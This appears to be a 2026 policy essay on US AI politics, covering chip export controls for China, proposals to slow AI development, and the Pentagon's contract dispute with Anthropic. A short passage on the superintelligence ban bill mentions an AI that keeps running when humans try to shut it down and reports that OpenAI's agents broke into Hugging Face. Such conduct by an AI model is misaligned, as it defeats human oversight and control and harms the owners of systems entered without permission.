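In 2025, supporters of tighter chip controls failed to get them into the defense bill. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. In 2026, the Senate's version of the defense bill contained three measures on chips.

| Bill | Sponsors named in reports | Main effect |
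|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Mast (R), Banks (R), Warren (D) | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for a period, limits remote access to them, and gives Congress more oversight |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R), Foster (D) | Requires a way to track where exported chips are |
| Match Act | Ricketts (R), with sponsors in both parties | Presses allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment |

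The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of chips abroad.

The push gained strength in November after reports about Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of helping China get restricted chips. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to try to keep the measures in the final defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Three days later, the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said he favored limiting chip exports and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" (Morgan, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*, 2026). The two leaders rarely agree on AI, but both wanted the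 defense bill to limit chip exports.

Some conservatives still objected. In his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out to avoid harming the American industry.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree. His approval mattered because export controls fall under his committee in the Senate. An amendment that Mast filed in June lists Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs as the responsible committees (House Rules Committee, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Scott agreed on 3 December.

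The measures had changed along the way. The Match Act would no longer ban companies such as ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking tools, from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would need US permission. In January the Blackwell ban was for at least two years. A version circulating in November would have made it permanent, and the text that Scott approved sets it at no less than 18 months, according to Eastland.

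As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final defense bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. Trump seems likely to accept the chip measures if they reach him. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said that Trump wants the military spending too much to veto the bill. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he could sign the ban without reversing himself.

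The committee vote in January is a better measure of support for the chip limits than a final vote on the defense bill would be. In July, the House passed its version by only 216 to 212, with six Democrats in favor, as Gungor and Guldogan (2026) reported in *US House passes defense authorization bill*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version because of the Iran war and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA FY 2027 Negotiations Delayed Due to Continued Disputes*. Democrats may therefore vote against the bill in December even if they support the chip limits, and Republicans may vote for it even if they dislike them.

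By then, the agreement also threatened less revenue. Nvidia had told investors to expect none from China, and after years of resistance it said it was open to government limits on exports to US adversaries. It also announced that some cloud companies abroad would have to use its tracking software, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested. ASML has more to lose, since it expects about a fifth of its revenue to come from China this year, but as a Dutch company it has no constituency in Congress.

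The main division over chips was between Congress and the president, and it had faded considerably by December. Both wanted to keep Blackwell chips from China. Their main disagreement was over whether the president could loosen the export controls on his own, in return for money or as part of a trade deal.

Support for chip controls doesn't necessarily reflect concern about AI safety. Keeping chips from a rival's military is a way to prevent misuse, and Ball and Buchanan listed it among the steps both parties could accept. But chip controls don't require American AI companies to make their models safe, and someone can support them purely to help those companies beat Chinese competitors.

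### The appeals to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it made three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators might catch a dangerous model, but their presence doesn't by itself slow development. The proposals about pace depended on other companies and governments joining in.

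The two House leaders responded within days. Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately" and linked it to AI leaders' comments about slowing down. Johnson also wanted AI to be safe, but said the companies could slow down on their own if they wished. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, an NPR report, quotes him objecting that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China".

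Johnson overlooked why the companies were asking for help. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that doesn't, and the danger remains because the competitor builds the same system. So every company could want the whole industry to slow down and still not slow down itself. Jeffries's answer was also incomplete, because he didn't say how long the slowdown should last or how to enforce it.

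Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar supplied both, more or less. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both chambers in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public from AI's risks. Crowell & Moring list some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence:

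- It can accelerate AI research and development.
- It can get into secured digital or physical systems without authorization.
- It can keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

What the ban covers depends on how the bill combines these criteria. If meeting any one were enough, the ban could cover systems that companies use today, since AI models already speed up some research and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a system must meet all of them, a developer could release a model that is very good at research and hacking as long as people could still turn it off.

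Other Democrats have taken similar positions. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, and would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned for a pause.

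Crowell & Moring lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas gaining support in both parties, but every sponsor or elected supporter it names for such a ban is a Democrat, except Sanders. The main Republican advocate of restrictions is Steve Bannon, who has influence among Trump's supporters but no vote in Congress. He and Sanders spoke separately at their September rally, and Bannon's support for restricting AI doesn't commit him to Sanders's bill or to a new federal agency.

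Democrats weren't united on urgency either. Although 107 of them had pressed Johnson for a vote before the election, NPR found that Democrats appeared ready to wait until they controlled a chamber. Waiting made sense if they expected to write a stronger law in January, but it is harder to reconcile with the word "immediately".

The disagreement over slowing AI development was therefore mostly between the parties, at least among those with power to act. Trump, who called AI risk a hoax the same week, sided with Johnson. Bannon's position shows that some of the Republican coalition disagrees, but that disagreement can affect a law only if it includes Republican legislators.

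### The argument from competition with China

Johnson's objection is the most common one to any slowdown. The argument is roughly that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, and that China is trying to build it and wouldn't stop just because American companies did. If the United States paused, China would catch up and might then use its lead to threaten others. A pause would therefore replace a danger from American AI with one from Chinese AI, which Americans would have less control over. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress adds that China treats AI as an existential race and invests accordingly.

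The argument is strongest against a long pause by one country. It is weaker in other cases, for several reasons.

A country can slow down without losing its lead if the lead is long enough. If American companies are 12 months ahead and stop for six while Chinese companies continue at the same speed, the Americans will still be about six months ahead when they resume. Nobody knows how large the lead is, but witnesses and lawmakers at Mast's January hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States. The Sanders–Casar pause could outlast the lead because it would continue until Congress created an agency. Members of both parties have tried since 2024, without success, to write even the small existing testing center into law.

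Chip controls also affect the argument over slowing development. If Mast is right that American chips could decide the race, withholding them should lengthen the American lead and leave more room for caution. Someone who supports both H200 sales to China and unrestricted speed at home has to explain why the United States should sell chips to a country whose progress is too alarming to allow a slowdown.

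A country that wins the race to build an AI system still won't control it if the system's developers can't. This objection matters little to people who think loss of control is unlikely, and much of the disagreement about a slowdown is about that likelihood. Whether a person has good reason to keep going depends on whether they fear misuse by China more than loss of control.

Most safety rules aren't moratoriums. Audits and incident reports needn't stop development, just as the states' disclosure laws don't. Johnson rejected a moratorium in reply to demands that included much milder measures, and a politician can oppose a moratorium while supporting those measures.

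Defenders of the China argument can answer some of this. Despite export controls, Chinese companies have stockpiled equipment, rented chips abroad and bought weaker chips that still proved useful, and Huawei has developed its own AI chips. A US lead that looks like a year could turn out to be a few months. Agreements with China would also need a way to detect cheating by either side, and a secret training project is harder to spot than a missile silo. These are good reasons to keep a unilateral pause short or make it depend on what China does, but they are much weaker reasons for Congress to require nothing.

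Fear of China makes Republicans willing to restrict Nvidia but unwilling to restrict OpenAI or Anthropic. Republican voters also give more weight than Democratic voters to competition with China. Support for chip controls therefore can't be counted as support for slower development, and some people support the controls with the opposite aim.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In the third dispute, a company wanted to restrict how the government used its AI. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and gave three competitors similar contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow any lawful use.

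In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to give up the two limits. He wrote that today's models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a contract that permits any lawful use would let it use AI to combine those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

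The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company setting the terms for military operations. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

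Anthropic sued in March, in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that officials had punished it for criticizing them in public. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute while it considered the case. Both were early rulings, and neither decided who should set limits on military AI. The courts had to consider whether the government had retaliated unlawfully, and it could have done so even if Hegseth was right about the contract.

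In Congress, Democrats were more critical of the administration. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon official, introduced a bill in March that would write limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance into law. Republicans were mostly quieter, but not all of them supported Hegseth. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticized the department for fighting the dispute in public. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the two sides to settle.

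This party divide was weaker than the one over slowing development. It also came in a year of broader tension between Congress and the Pentagon, whose public disagreements Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Some of the Republican unease may therefore have had little to do with AI.

A person can want strict limits on military AI and still object to a company imposing them by contract. Contracts are also weak protection, because a department that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another, as this one did. Slotkin's approach would apply to every supplier and let elected legislators set the limits.

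The accord that Amodei signed at the White House in September doesn't settle what the military may do with his company's models.

### Which part of the agreement failed

| Dispute | Where the main line ran | Aims | Priority | Means | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Between Congress and the president | Shared | President gave sales and trade more weight | Largely shared in Congress | Failed |
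| Slowing development | Between the parties' leaders in the House | Shared in general terms | Failed | Failed | Disputed |
| Military use | Between a company and the administration, with Democrats in Congress more critical | Shared in public statements | Unclear | Disputed | Failed |

Agreement on aims held up best, although the evidence for it is mostly what people said. The department's assurance about surveillance did not restrict what it could do, for example, while a binding limit would have. On chips and military use, the parties mainly disagreed about who should decide. On slowing development, they disagreed about how much of America's lead to risk and whether the government should use compulsion at all.

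The three cases aren't a representative sample of AI policy, because quiet agreements rarely become news. All three also took place under one president, who has strong views on trade, likes making deals with companies and has little patience with criticism. Under another Republican, the argument over chip licenses might never have started. The evidence is also stronger on chips, where a committee went against the White House's stated wishes in a recorded vote. The evidence on slowing development and military use is mostly speeches, letters and bills, which commit legislators to much less.

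The chip case shows that Republicans in Congress will limit a Republican president's discretion over AI when they see a threat from a foreign enemy, but it can't show that they would do the same when the danger comes from an American company's model.
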